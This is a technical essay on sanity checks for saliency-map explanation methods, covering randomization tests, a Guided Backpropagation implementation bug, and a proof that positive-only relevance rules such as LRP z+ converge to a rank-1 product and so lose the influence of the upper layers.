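Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, cutting off extreme values, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. *Understanding Deep Networks* (2019) draws each layer's new weights from the distribution that initialized the layer before training. The choice of distribution affects the size of the signal. If a neuron has 1,024 inputs of typical size 1 and its weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the weighted sum of its inputs is typically only $0.01 \times \sqrt{1024} = 0.32$, and the signal shrinks again at the next such layer. This shrinkage usually doesn't show in heat maps because the software rescales each map before displaying it.

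### Scoring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four scores. Two of the scores are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. Each map's $m$ pixels get ranks from lowest to highest, and if $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, the correlation (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}.$$

The signed version of the rank correlation ranks the scores as they are, while the absolute version first removes the minus signs, as many heat map displays do. If randomization flips the sign of every score without changing its size, the signed correlation is −1 and the absolute correlation is 1.

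SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two maps, in this case 5 pixels wide. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

averaged over all windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern.

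The fourth score uses histograms of oriented gradients, where "gradient" means a change in brightness across the picture, not the network's gradient. The software divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, measures the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' measurements. Adebayo and colleagues used this score and SSIM only for ImageNet photographs, because both suit natural images better than small pictures of digits or clothes.

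To see how unrelated maps score, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, they were within 0.005. Comparing two noise maps also gave values near zero, the largest being 0.078 for the edge histograms with uniform noise. A score of 0.5 or more is therefore far above what noise produces.

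This calibration is incomplete, however, because random noise has nothing in common with the photograph, while two maps of the same photograph can share its outline even if the weights contributed nothing to either. For methods that multiply by the input, the expected score can therefore be well above zero even when the weights contribute nothing.

### The maps that changed and the maps that stayed the same

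Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). One small network had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 1,024 neurons below its logits and reached 99.2% test accuracy. The other had only dense layers and reached 98.7%.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed drastically as soon as the last layer had random weights, and kept changing as the cascade reached lower layers. Re-initializing the last layer doesn't alter the last convolution's feature maps, but it changes the proportions in which Grad-CAM combines them.

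Grad-CAM's coarse maps make its similarity scores harder to interpret. A 7 by 7 grid has only 49 independent values, even after it is enlarged. The rank correlation between two unrelated maps typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{48} = 0.14$ when they have 49 independent values, but by only about 0.004 when they have 50,000. SSIM has a different problem with enlarged maps, because a window 5 pixels wide lies well inside one 32-pixel grid cell. Both maps are almost flat there, so the constant $c_2$ can bring the second factor close to 1 whatever the maps show. A moderate score for Grad-CAM on a single image is therefore weak evidence that the method ignores the weights.

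Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. According to the 2018 paper, both gave nearly the same pictures for a trained network as for one whose weights were all random. Adebayo and colleagues also saw that the pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. They concluded that the methods that fail can't support tasks such as debugging a model or finding outliers in the data.

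The object remained visible in the Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps throughout the cascade, but some of the maps' similarity scores fell sharply.

### A bug in Guided Backpropagation

Part of the result for Guided Backpropagation was wrong. Before publication, an anonymous reviewer thought the manuscript described the method incorrectly and asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so the result should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero.

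Sixt and colleagues later obtained different Guided Backpropagation maps from those in the paper. In a footnote, they report that they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' implementation. The bug had kept the maps of both guided methods identical even when the randomization reached the early layers.

An erratum in *sanity checks saliency*, the code repository for the tests, corrects the claim in an earlier version of the paper that Guided Backpropagation was completely invariant to re-initialized weights. According to the erratum, the method is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a later paper also led by Adebayo, makes this narrower claim and extends it to DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and certain variants of LRP.

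The narrower claim doesn't depend on the faulty code. Sixt and colleagues ran the top-down cascade on VGG-16 with different software and 200 ImageNet images, using SSIM to compare the maps. For one group of methods, which included Guided Backpropagation, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had reached convolutional layers, while the maps of the other methods changed. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50. For Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP with $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score, to avoid counting a change of sign alone as a new pattern.

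The original maps are poor evidence that Guided Grad-CAM ignores the upper layers. A correctly computed map contains Grad-CAM as a factor, and Grad-CAM responds to those layers. Re-initializing the last layer should therefore change which regions of the map are bright, even if the fine detail within them stays the same. The pixel-for-pixel match that the reviewer noticed suggests that the original maps lacked this factor.

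The same doubt applies to one of the paper's most striking pictures, which shows an X-ray from a contest to build models that predict a child's age from the skeleton. Beside the X-ray are two Guided Backpropagation maps, one from a trained Inception v4 network and one from the same architecture with completely random weights. The caption calls them "virtually indistinguishable". But the second network's lower layers are random too, and according to the erratum, random weights in those layers distort the map. Unless someone recomputes it with corrected code, the picture isn't reliable evidence that a medical heat map can stay the same when all of a model's weights are randomized. The corrected claim covers only the case where the upper layers are randomized and the lower ones are intact.

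A later replication appears to clear Guided Backpropagation altogether. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) thought the original test lacked a formal threshold for calling two maps similar. They repeated the layer-by-layer version on five networks with 900 ImageNet images and counted a map as changed if its SSIM with the original was below 0.99. All seven methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. When they compared this with the 2018 result, Adebayo referred them to Sixt and colleagues' account of the bug.

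A method can pass Sriram and Conati's test and still be invariant to the upper layers. Its overall score is the average of $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ over all layers and images, and it passes if the average is at least 0.01. Suppose a method's map is unchanged for 12 of VGG-16's 13 randomized versions and has an SSIM of 0.8 for the other. Its average is $0.2/13 = 0.015$, so it passes. Sriram and Conati also seem never to have randomized the classification layer, since they list 13 randomized versions of VGG-16, as many as it has convolutional layers, and 16 of ResNet-50, as many as it has residual blocks. Even so, the two guided methods had their lowest scores on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, while most of the other methods scored consistently high.

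### When the input is multiplied in

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps still resemble the input after randomization for a different reason. Gradient times input multiplies by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Neither factor depends on the weights. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input image.

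A three-pixel example shows how the result depends on whether the maps keep their signs. Let the pixel values be $(1, 0.1, 0)$, and let two unrelated networks have the gradients $(-0.5, 0.8, 0.9)$ and $(0.7, -0.6, -0.4)$. Multiplying each gradient by the input, pixel by pixel, gives the maps $(-0.5, 0.08, 0)$ and $(0.7, -0.06, 0)$. In absolute value, both maps rank the bright pixel first, the dim one second and the black one last, so their rank correlation is 1. If the signs are kept, one map's ranking is the reverse of the other's, and the correlation is −1.

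Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect directly by multiplying the same input by two random vectors, which stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and comparing the products. On MNIST, the structure of the input dominated the result. A reviewer objected that the effect was largely specific to MNIST, where much of each image is black and therefore zero. The reviewer thought the underlying fault of these methods was that they treat the value zero as special.

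Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already examined the problem in *A Note About*, a reply to a workshop paper which claimed that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan, who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, and Taly attributed this result to two choices in the analysis, ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that were bound to score zero.

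With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an Integrated Gradients score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps of the same digit therefore tie at zero in the same places, and after the minus signs are removed, all these pixels rank below the rest. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation for a large image is approximately

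$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This follows from the variance of the ranks. The numerator comes from the gap in rank between the zero and nonzero pixels, which both maps share. The term $(1-p)^2$ comes from the order of the nonzero pixels, which is unrelated between the maps. With half the pixels at zero, the correlation is 0.86, consistent with Sundararajan and Taly, who found a value above 0.8 by simulation. With 80% at zero, it is 0.98, although the two networks have nothing in common.

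They then left out the black pixels and repeated the cascade, averaging over 50 MNIST images. The absolute rank correlation dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it didn't fall to zero, they multiplied each image by pairs of random vectors. The average correlation between the resulting maps was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437, so the input alone produces about as much similarity as remained. When they kept the signs and used all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.

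These numbers show that Integrated Gradients does depend on the upper layers. Guided Backpropagation's backward signal, by contrast, loses most of the information from those layers before any multiplication by the input. Maps from the two methods can still look equally stable when a display shows only absolute values.

Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their pictures of an 8, parts of the digit switched from positive to negative as the weights became random, and the highlighted areas broke up into disconnected pieces. Rescaling the maps also hides a change in the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores. This sum still equals the change in the logit, but it approached zero as the weights became random. They say they haven't shown that such methods are trustworthy, only that the workshop results didn't prove them untrustworthy.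 They also agree that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, so careless displays can lose information that the scores contain.

Another option is to leave out the multiplication by the input, which removes the copy of the image but also gives up completeness. A feature's contribution depends on its value, so a multiplied map can correctly show the outline of a digit, but that outline isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

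### Similarity from the way a map is scaled

Some maps get high similarity scores because of how the software normalizes them. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a small vision transformer for medical images that builds its own heat map. The model divides an image into 196 patches, computes evidence for each class at each patch, and applies a softmax to the evidence, so the resulting scores are all positive and add up to 1. The study included 168 parameter randomization checks.

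Cosine similarity can be misleading for a map like this. It is the dot product of two maps divided by the product of their lengths, and two maps made up of similar positive numbers point in nearly the same direction whatever their pattern. If the scores in each map have a standard deviation equal to 30% of their mean, two maps with completely unrelated patterns still have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + 0.3^2) = 0.92$. Replacing one of them with a perfectly flat map raises the similarity to 0.96, so a trained map could score very high against a map that contains no information.

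Comparing only the highest-scoring patches avoids this. If two maps rank the patches independently, the top tenth of one shares on average 10% of its patches with the top tenth of the other, however flat the maps are. The two scores also differ when the maps are similar. Angelakis converted the trained networks to 8-bit arithmetic, which is supposed to leave the maps unchanged, and compared 3,600 maps before and after. The mean cosine similarity was 0.99996 and the mean overlap of the top tenths was 0.969. The cosine was almost exactly 1 even though about 3% of the highest-scoring patches had changed. The overlap is more useful after a randomization, because the test is meant to show whether the map still highlights the same places.

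### Training on scrambled labels

The data randomization test compares saliency maps of the same images from two networks, one trained on the true labels and one on permuted labels. Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a network on them until its training accuracy was above 95%. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, the network could reach this accuracy only by memorizing individual examples, and it did no better than chance on the test images.

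Adebayo and colleagues argue that if the maps are alike, the method doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels, so it can't explain what the network learned about that relationship. They report that some of the methods they tested were insensitive to both the labels and the weights.

This is a weaker test of upper-layer invariance than the cascade. Training a new network changes every layer, so a difference between the maps can't be traced to particular layers. MNIST's black pixels still complicate the comparison. The Guided Backpropagation result also needs caution, because two separately trained networks have different lower layers, and a correct implementation responds to those differences.

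One of the paper's reviewers questioned the reasoning behind the label test. A network that has to memorize pictures may use the same features as one that has to classify them, since the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 also help to tell one handwritten 3 from another. Two faithful maps could then highlight the same strokes, although the networks use them for different purposes. The reviewer nevertheless expected some difference between the maps. After the revision, the reviewer raised the paper's score to 8 but still wanted a thorough discussion of the test.

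## Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

The z+ rule passes each neuron's relevance to the neurons below it in shares, and no share is negative. For layer $l$ these shares form a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for each neuron in the layer and one row for each neuron below. The map for class $k$ is then a product of matrices, as it is for the gradient:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_k\, f_k(x).$$

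The vector $v_k$ again selects the class, and $f_k(x)$ is that class's logit. As with the gradient, re-initializing the upper layers changes only the vector that reaches the lower factors. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices turns every vector into nearly the same pattern.

### The theorem and its proof

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, which is $c$ times a single number, so $v$ affects only the size and sign of the result.

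The theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other, the product converges to a rank-1 matrix:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T.$$

A column of zeros is excluded because it has no direction and so can't line up with the others. Columns at right angles to each other are also excluded. In the extreme case, the identity matrix, all the columns are at right angles, and multiplying the matrix by itself never brings them closer together. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no nonzero entry in the same row. For $Z_l$, this means that the two neurons have no positively contributing input in common. Neurons in a dense layer draw on the same large set of inputs, and Sixt and colleagues state that dense layers meet the conditions.

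The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product so far. Because the matrices are non-negative, these columns have no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Multiplying the product on the right by the next matrix makes each new column a combination of the old columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone and the cone can't widen.

In symbols, let $s_n$ be the cosine of the largest angle after $n$ matrices, and let $u_i$ be the columns of the product, scaled to length 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the mixing weights of two new columns, the cosine between these columns is

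$$\frac{\sum_{ij} a_i b_j\, u_i^T u_j}{\left\|\sum_i a_i u_i\right\| \left\|\sum_j b_j u_j\right\|} \;\geq\; \frac{\sum_{ij} a_i b_j\, s_n}{\sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j} = s_n.$$

The bound on the numerator holds because every pair of old columns has a cosine of at least $s_n$. The bound on the denominator follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Both steps require nonnegative weights, so the argument fails if the matrices contain negative values.

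The cosine $s_n$ therefore never falls, and since it can't exceed 1, it approaches a limit. Sixt and colleagues show that if this limit were below 1, infinitely many of the remaining matrices would each multiply $s_n$ by a factor that exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount, which would eventually push it above 1. So the limit must be 1, except in the excluded cases. Hajnal (1976) and Friedland (2006) had already proved similar results for square matrices. Network layers differ in width, but successive layers can be grouped into square blocks.

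The proof controls only the directions of the columns, so the entries of a long product could still grow without limit or shrink to zero. The z+ rule prevents this because the shares in each column add up to 1, as do the entries in each column of any product of such matrices. All the columns then approach the same vector $c$, every entry of $\gamma$ is 1, and the map for class $k$ approaches $f_k(x)\, c$. In this limit, the upper layers affect the map only through the logit, which sets its scale and sign. This explains why randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole Deep Taylor Decomposition map, since a random last layer can easily give a negative logit.

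### Four layers worked out

Suppose a network has two inputs, two classes and four layers that all share relevance in the same way:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each pass starts with a relevance of 1, the first column of the product is the map for the first class, and the second column is the map for the second class. The maps approach each other quickly:

| Number of layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Angle between them |
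|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 33° |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 10° |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 3° |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9° |

We can imitate re-initializing the top layer by replacing the rightmost factor with the matrix whose columns are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The old top layer sent 70% of the first class's relevance to the first neuron below, while the new one sends 90% to the second. This turns the starting signal for the first class by 60°, but the map moves only from (0.575, 0.425) to about (0.559, 0.441). That is a turn of less than 2°, which a viewer would not notice.

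A matrix with a negative entry can behave quite differently:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^4 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $B$ rotates a vector by 45° and stretches it, so the angle between two signals stays the same however many layers they pass through. After four layers, the maps for the two classes are (−4, 0) and (0, −4), which are still at right angles. Putting the same new matrix at the top turns the first class's starting signal by 39°, and its map also turns by 39°, to (−2, −1.6).

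Negative entries don't guarantee that a matrix product avoids convergence. The matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has a fourth power with columns (41, −40) and (−40, 41). The two classes get almost the same pattern with opposite signs, so they would look nearly identical in a display of absolute values. Sixt and colleagues describe negative relevance as crucial for avoiding convergence, which doesn't imply that it is always sufficient. Products of random signed matrices also converge eventually, but wider matrices take more layers to do so, and typical networks are hundreds of neurons wide and only tens of layers deep.

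### Finite depth, convolutions and skip connections

The theorem is about infinite products, but a network such as VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Whether the upper layers matter in practice depends on how quickly the product converges.

In the example, each layer reduces the difference between two maps to 30% of what it was, so four layers leave $0.3^4 = 0.8\%$. The columns of $A$ overlap by $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, the sum of the smaller entry in each row, and the remaining 0.3 of the difference survives. For any matrix of z+ shares, one layer multiplies the difference between two signals with the same total by at most 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two columns. This bound holds even if every layer is different and the sequence has no limit. If the smallest overlap were only 0.1, the bound would allow $0.9^{16} = 19\%$ of the difference to survive 16 layers, so even a deep network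 may keep a noticeable part of it.

Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as if its filters covered one position. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed this only slightly. Wide layers speed up convergence because each new column is an average over many old ones, and such averages are nearly alike. Once the columns agree to the last stored digit, the top layers can no longer affect the pattern. Because the simulated matrices were random, these speeds may not hold for a trained network.

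Convolutions slow the convergence because they connect only nearby positions. In a 1 by 1 convolution, neurons at different positions share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles and the theorem's condition fails. The relevance at each position still converges, but only among that position's channels (the separate numbers the layer stores there). The upper layers can then make a region of the map brighter or darker but can't change the detail inside it.

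With 3 by 3 filters, the regions overlap, and each further layer spreads the relevance one position in every direction. On a 7 by 7 grid, the size of ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, neurons at opposite edges share an input after three such layers. On a 56 by 56 grid, this would take 28 layers. Convergence across the whole image therefore happens mainly in dense layers and on the small grids near the top of the network. According to Sixt and colleagues, the overlapping filters on ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid are enough to cause considerable convergence across the image, although the network has only one dense layer.

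Skip connections let part of the signal bypass a block of layers unchanged. If half of the relevance in the example took such a path at every step, each layer's matrix would be $\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A$, where $I$ is the identity. Each block would then preserve 65% of the difference between two maps instead of 30%, so 18% would remain after four blocks and only 0.1% after 16, as many as ResNet-50 has. The real split varies with the activations, but as long as both parts are non-negative, skip connections only slow the convergence.

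### Measuring the loss layer by layer

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They run an image through the network and choose a layer where the backward pass will start. At that layer, they replace the real backward signal with a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then propagate it back to the pixels using the rules of the method under test. They repeat this with a second random vector and compute the cosine similarity of the two signals at each layer along the way.

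Two random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so the cosine starts close to 0. If it reaches 1, the lower layers have turned two unrelated signals into the same pattern. A cosine of −1 also means a single pattern, but with opposite signs, so only the absolute value matters. The written formula omits the absolute value, but without it the random signs would leave about half the cosines of a fully converged method at −1. It would be more direct to compute the whole matrix product and compare its two largest singular values, the factors by which it stretches its two strongest directions. Sixt and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation for matrices of this size.

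The experiments used three networks to cover different designs. These were a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. For each method, the experiments measured 1,000 backward paths, using five random vectors for each of 200 validation images.

All the methods except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, or an angle of at most about 8°. LRP with $\alpha = 5, \beta = 4$ converged less strongly than the rest on VGG-16. The z+ rule, PatternNet and an altered version of DeepLIFT converged fastest. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the z+ rule's median cosine was above $1 - 10^{-6}$, an angle of less than 0.1°.

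CSC isolates the effect of the backward rule because it leaves the forward pass unchanged. For a convolutional layer, however, it compares the two signals separately at each position, using only the channels there. Two maps can therefore have a cosine of 1 at every position and still be bright in different regions. The cosine also jumps at the input, where each position has only three channels, so two signals align more easily.

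The parameter randomization test covers this gap because SSIM compares whole maps. The methods that converge under CSC are the ones whose maps kept an SSIM close to 1 in Sixt and colleagues' top-down cascade. Their maps also hardly changed when the researchers asked for an explanation of a random class. The two measurements therefore support each other, since CSC shows where the backward pass loses the information and SSIM shows that the final map barely changes.

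The theorem also explains why the maps can persist through so much of the cascade. The pattern $c$ comes from the layers that are still trained, so it stays the same as long as enough of them remain below the randomized part. It changes when the cascade reaches the lowest layers.

### LRP with negative shares

LRP-αβ allows negative shares when $\beta > 0$, so the theorem covers only the setting $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$, which is the z+ rule. The other settings need experiments. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the matrices of positive and negative shares, both written as positive numbers that add up to 1 in each column. Since $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, the rule's matrix is

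$$\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^- = Z^+ + \beta\,(Z^+ - Z^-).$$

The first term is the z+ rule, which makes the columns converge. Each column of the second term sums to zero, and β determines how much that term can disrupt the convergence.

At $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$, the most common setting with negative shares, those shares had too little effect to stop the method from converging. In simulations with random matrices, Sixt and colleagues found convergence as long as the weight on the negative entries stayed below about 4, so they added $\alpha = 5, \beta = 4$ to their evaluation. With this setting, the method converged less on VGG-16 but still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

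The larger setting also made the maps noisier. If a neuron has both positive and negative contributions, the shares it passes down add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to $\alpha + \beta$, which is 1, 3 and 9 for the three settings. At $\alpha = 5, \beta = 4$, a neuron with relevance 1 passes down +5 and −4, so the map depends on large numbers that nearly cancel and is sensitive to small changes in either. Raising $\beta$ is therefore a poor way to recover the influence of the upper layers.

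A newer rule, LRP-γ, multiplies the positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before it computes the shares. With $\gamma = 0$ it is LRP-z, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. With a large γ, the method therefore loses the influence of the upper layers that LRP-z keeps.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet does not restrict signs, but it converges because of how it estimates the direction of a neuron's signal. It multiplies the neuron's weights by the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs, which is essentially one step of power iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors the most. Repeating the step turns almost any starting vector towards that direction, and a single step turns it part of the way.

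Suppose two inputs vary independently, with variances 10 and 1, and two neurons have the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. PatternNet's formula gives the directions (0.91, 0.09) and (0.91, −0.09), which are only 11° apart. The backward pass uses these directions in place of the weights, so it sends both neurons' signals almost entirely to the first input.

In VGG-16, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest in almost all of PatternNet's matrices. Sixt and colleagues add that PatternNet may even be supposed to converge to one direction, because its purpose is to recover the signal in the data. That defence is reasonable if the user wants to know which signal dominates the inputs, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose one class over another.

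PatternAttribution multiplies the directions by the weights entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that this leads to convergence, because the known results on such products of matrices were not strong enough. A chain of matrices converges if each one has a dominant direction and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers match, so that the same part of the signal is strengthened repeatedly. For empirical evidence, they measured how well neighbouring layers of VGG-16 match, after reducing its 3 by 3 filters to 1 by 1. When they took the neighbouring layer into account, the first direction became less dominant for the plain weights but more dominant at some layers for PatternAttribution.

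Together with the CSC results, this makes convergence very plausible for the network they tested. However, they had only one set of pattern matrices, which they list as a limitation. PatternAttribution's maps do behave as expected under convergence. In their VGG-16 example, randomizing the last layer flipped the sign of the whole map but left its pattern unchanged.

### Why DeepLIFT keeps its dependence on the upper layers

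DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in the study that passed. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the exchange between the positive and negative parts of its signal.

They tested this explanation by removing the exchange. In the altered version, the positive part travels only through positive weights and the negative part only through negative weights. The positive part then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, and the theorem applies. The negative part passes through matrices with no positive entries, but the product of two such matrices is non-negative, so grouping the layers in pairs gives the same result. As predicted, the altered version converged, and it was among the fastest to do so. (On ResNet-50, numerical problems produced cosines of 0 in the lowest layers, so the result there is less clear.)

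Taking the positive part of the signed matrix $B$ from the example replaces its −1 with 0. This leaves the columns (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45° apart. In the fourth power of the new matrix, the columns are (1, 4) and (0, 1), only 14° apart, and the angle keeps shrinking with depth. The columns of $B$ itself stay at right angles when it is raised to the same powers.

Removing the exchange was enough to make DeepLIFT fail, which is strong evidence that the exchange protects it in these networks. DeepLIFT may still converge in some cases. The matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) shows that signed products sometimes do.

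DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad need a separate explanation because they clip the signal itself, so their backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices.

### The theory behind the z+ rule

The convergence of the z+ rule raises a question about Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory meant to justify it. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) traced the flaw to how the theory chooses root points, the reference points from which it measures each input's contribution.

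A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within the linear region around the input, where no neuron switches on or off, so the root point must also lie in that region. Deep Taylor Decomposition expands the network layer by layer, partly because a suitable root point for the whole network is hard to find. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region the root points can come from.

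If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input, which produces the noisy maps the theory was meant to avoid. If the root points move with the input, the result also depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a user could choose it to produce any map.

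The z+ rule belongs to the second case because its root point moves with the input. It is therefore consistent with the theory, but so would be a rule that gives a completely different map. This choice of root point makes the matrices non-negative, which leads to the convergence to rank 1.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the root points used in practice are valid. They built a random network with three layers of ten neurons and compared the gradient at 1,000 inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. The gradients must be equal if the two points are in the same region. Every rule they tested produced some root points that failed this check. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample refutes the claim that the rules always give valid root points. Deeper networks can have far more regions, which would make the problem worse.

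Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions. But each application of the expansion would then add another derivative, so a network with $n$ layers would need derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it's unclear how such chains would behave, and they see no way to repair the theory.

### Replies from LRP's developers

Some of the theory's developers noticed this problem in practice before the theorem appeared. In a 2018 review that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues advised using fewer fully connected layers so that the relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. This advice fits the theorem, because fully connected layers converge fastest.

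Arras, Osman and Samek, one of LRP's original developers, replied more directly in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). They evaluated attribution methods on networks that answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated scenes. The program that draws a scene also records which pixels belong to each object, so the relevant pixels for a question like this are known. One score is the share of a map's relevance that falls on the right object.

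The z+ rule did particularly well, which seems hard to reconcile with it ignoring the upper layers. Sixt and Landgraf quote Arras and colleagues as suggesting that the problem might become predominant only in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 z+ maps under two changes. They first computed the map for a wrong answer from the same category, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and it looked the same. They then kept the answer but changed the question, and the map highlighted different objects.

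The design of the network explains both results. Its convolutional layers encode the scene on an 8 by 8 grid, and the next stage processes all 4,096 pairs of grid positions, each combined with a numerical summary of the question. A new question therefore changes the activations partway through the network, which the z+ rule uses to compute its shares. The answer enters only at the top, where it has little effect on the map the rule produces. For a question about one object, a map can therefore highlight the right object without depending on how the last layers compute the answer.

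This experiment and the convergence in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network both weaken the suggestion that only very deep networks are affected. Sixt and Landgraf changed the output being explained rather than randomizing the last layer, but under the z+ rule both changes act on the lower layers in the same way, by giving them a different starting vector.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) offers another explanation for why LRP responds so little when the upper layers are randomized. Binder, too, was one of LRP's original authors. He and his colleagues also write LRP as a product of matrices whose columns add up to 1, and they derive limits on the size of the scores. For the z+ rule, the scores at any layer are non-negative and add up to at most 1 if the pass starts with a relevance of 1. For LRP-αβ with $\beta >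 0$, the limit grows with the number of layers and with β, but it doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The corresponding limit for the gradient is proportional to the product of all the layers' weight norms. Binder and colleagues regard LRP's independence from weight size as a form of robustness and say it explains the weak response to randomization.

The bounds explain why LRP is insensitive to the size of the weights. Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by ten leaves its z+ shares unchanged. But the bounds don't explain why the pattern stays the same, because the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy them while putting all the relevance on different inputs. Randomization tests usually rescale the maps before comparing them, so a difference in size would disappear for the gradient as well. The tests compare the pattern, and the rank-1 theorem explains why it stays the same.

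In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, much of the difference between the methods came from scale. They added noise to copies of an image, averaged the maps of 25 copies, and measured the distance between two such averages. On ResNet-50, the typical distance for squared-gradient maps was 447 times that for the z+ rule. After they scaled the averaged maps to the same length, the ratio fell to 2.2.

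## Why Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet redraw the image

The rank-1 theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, because they clip negative values in the backward signal to zero. Clipping signals of 3 and −2 separately at a neuron gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but clipping their sum gives 1.

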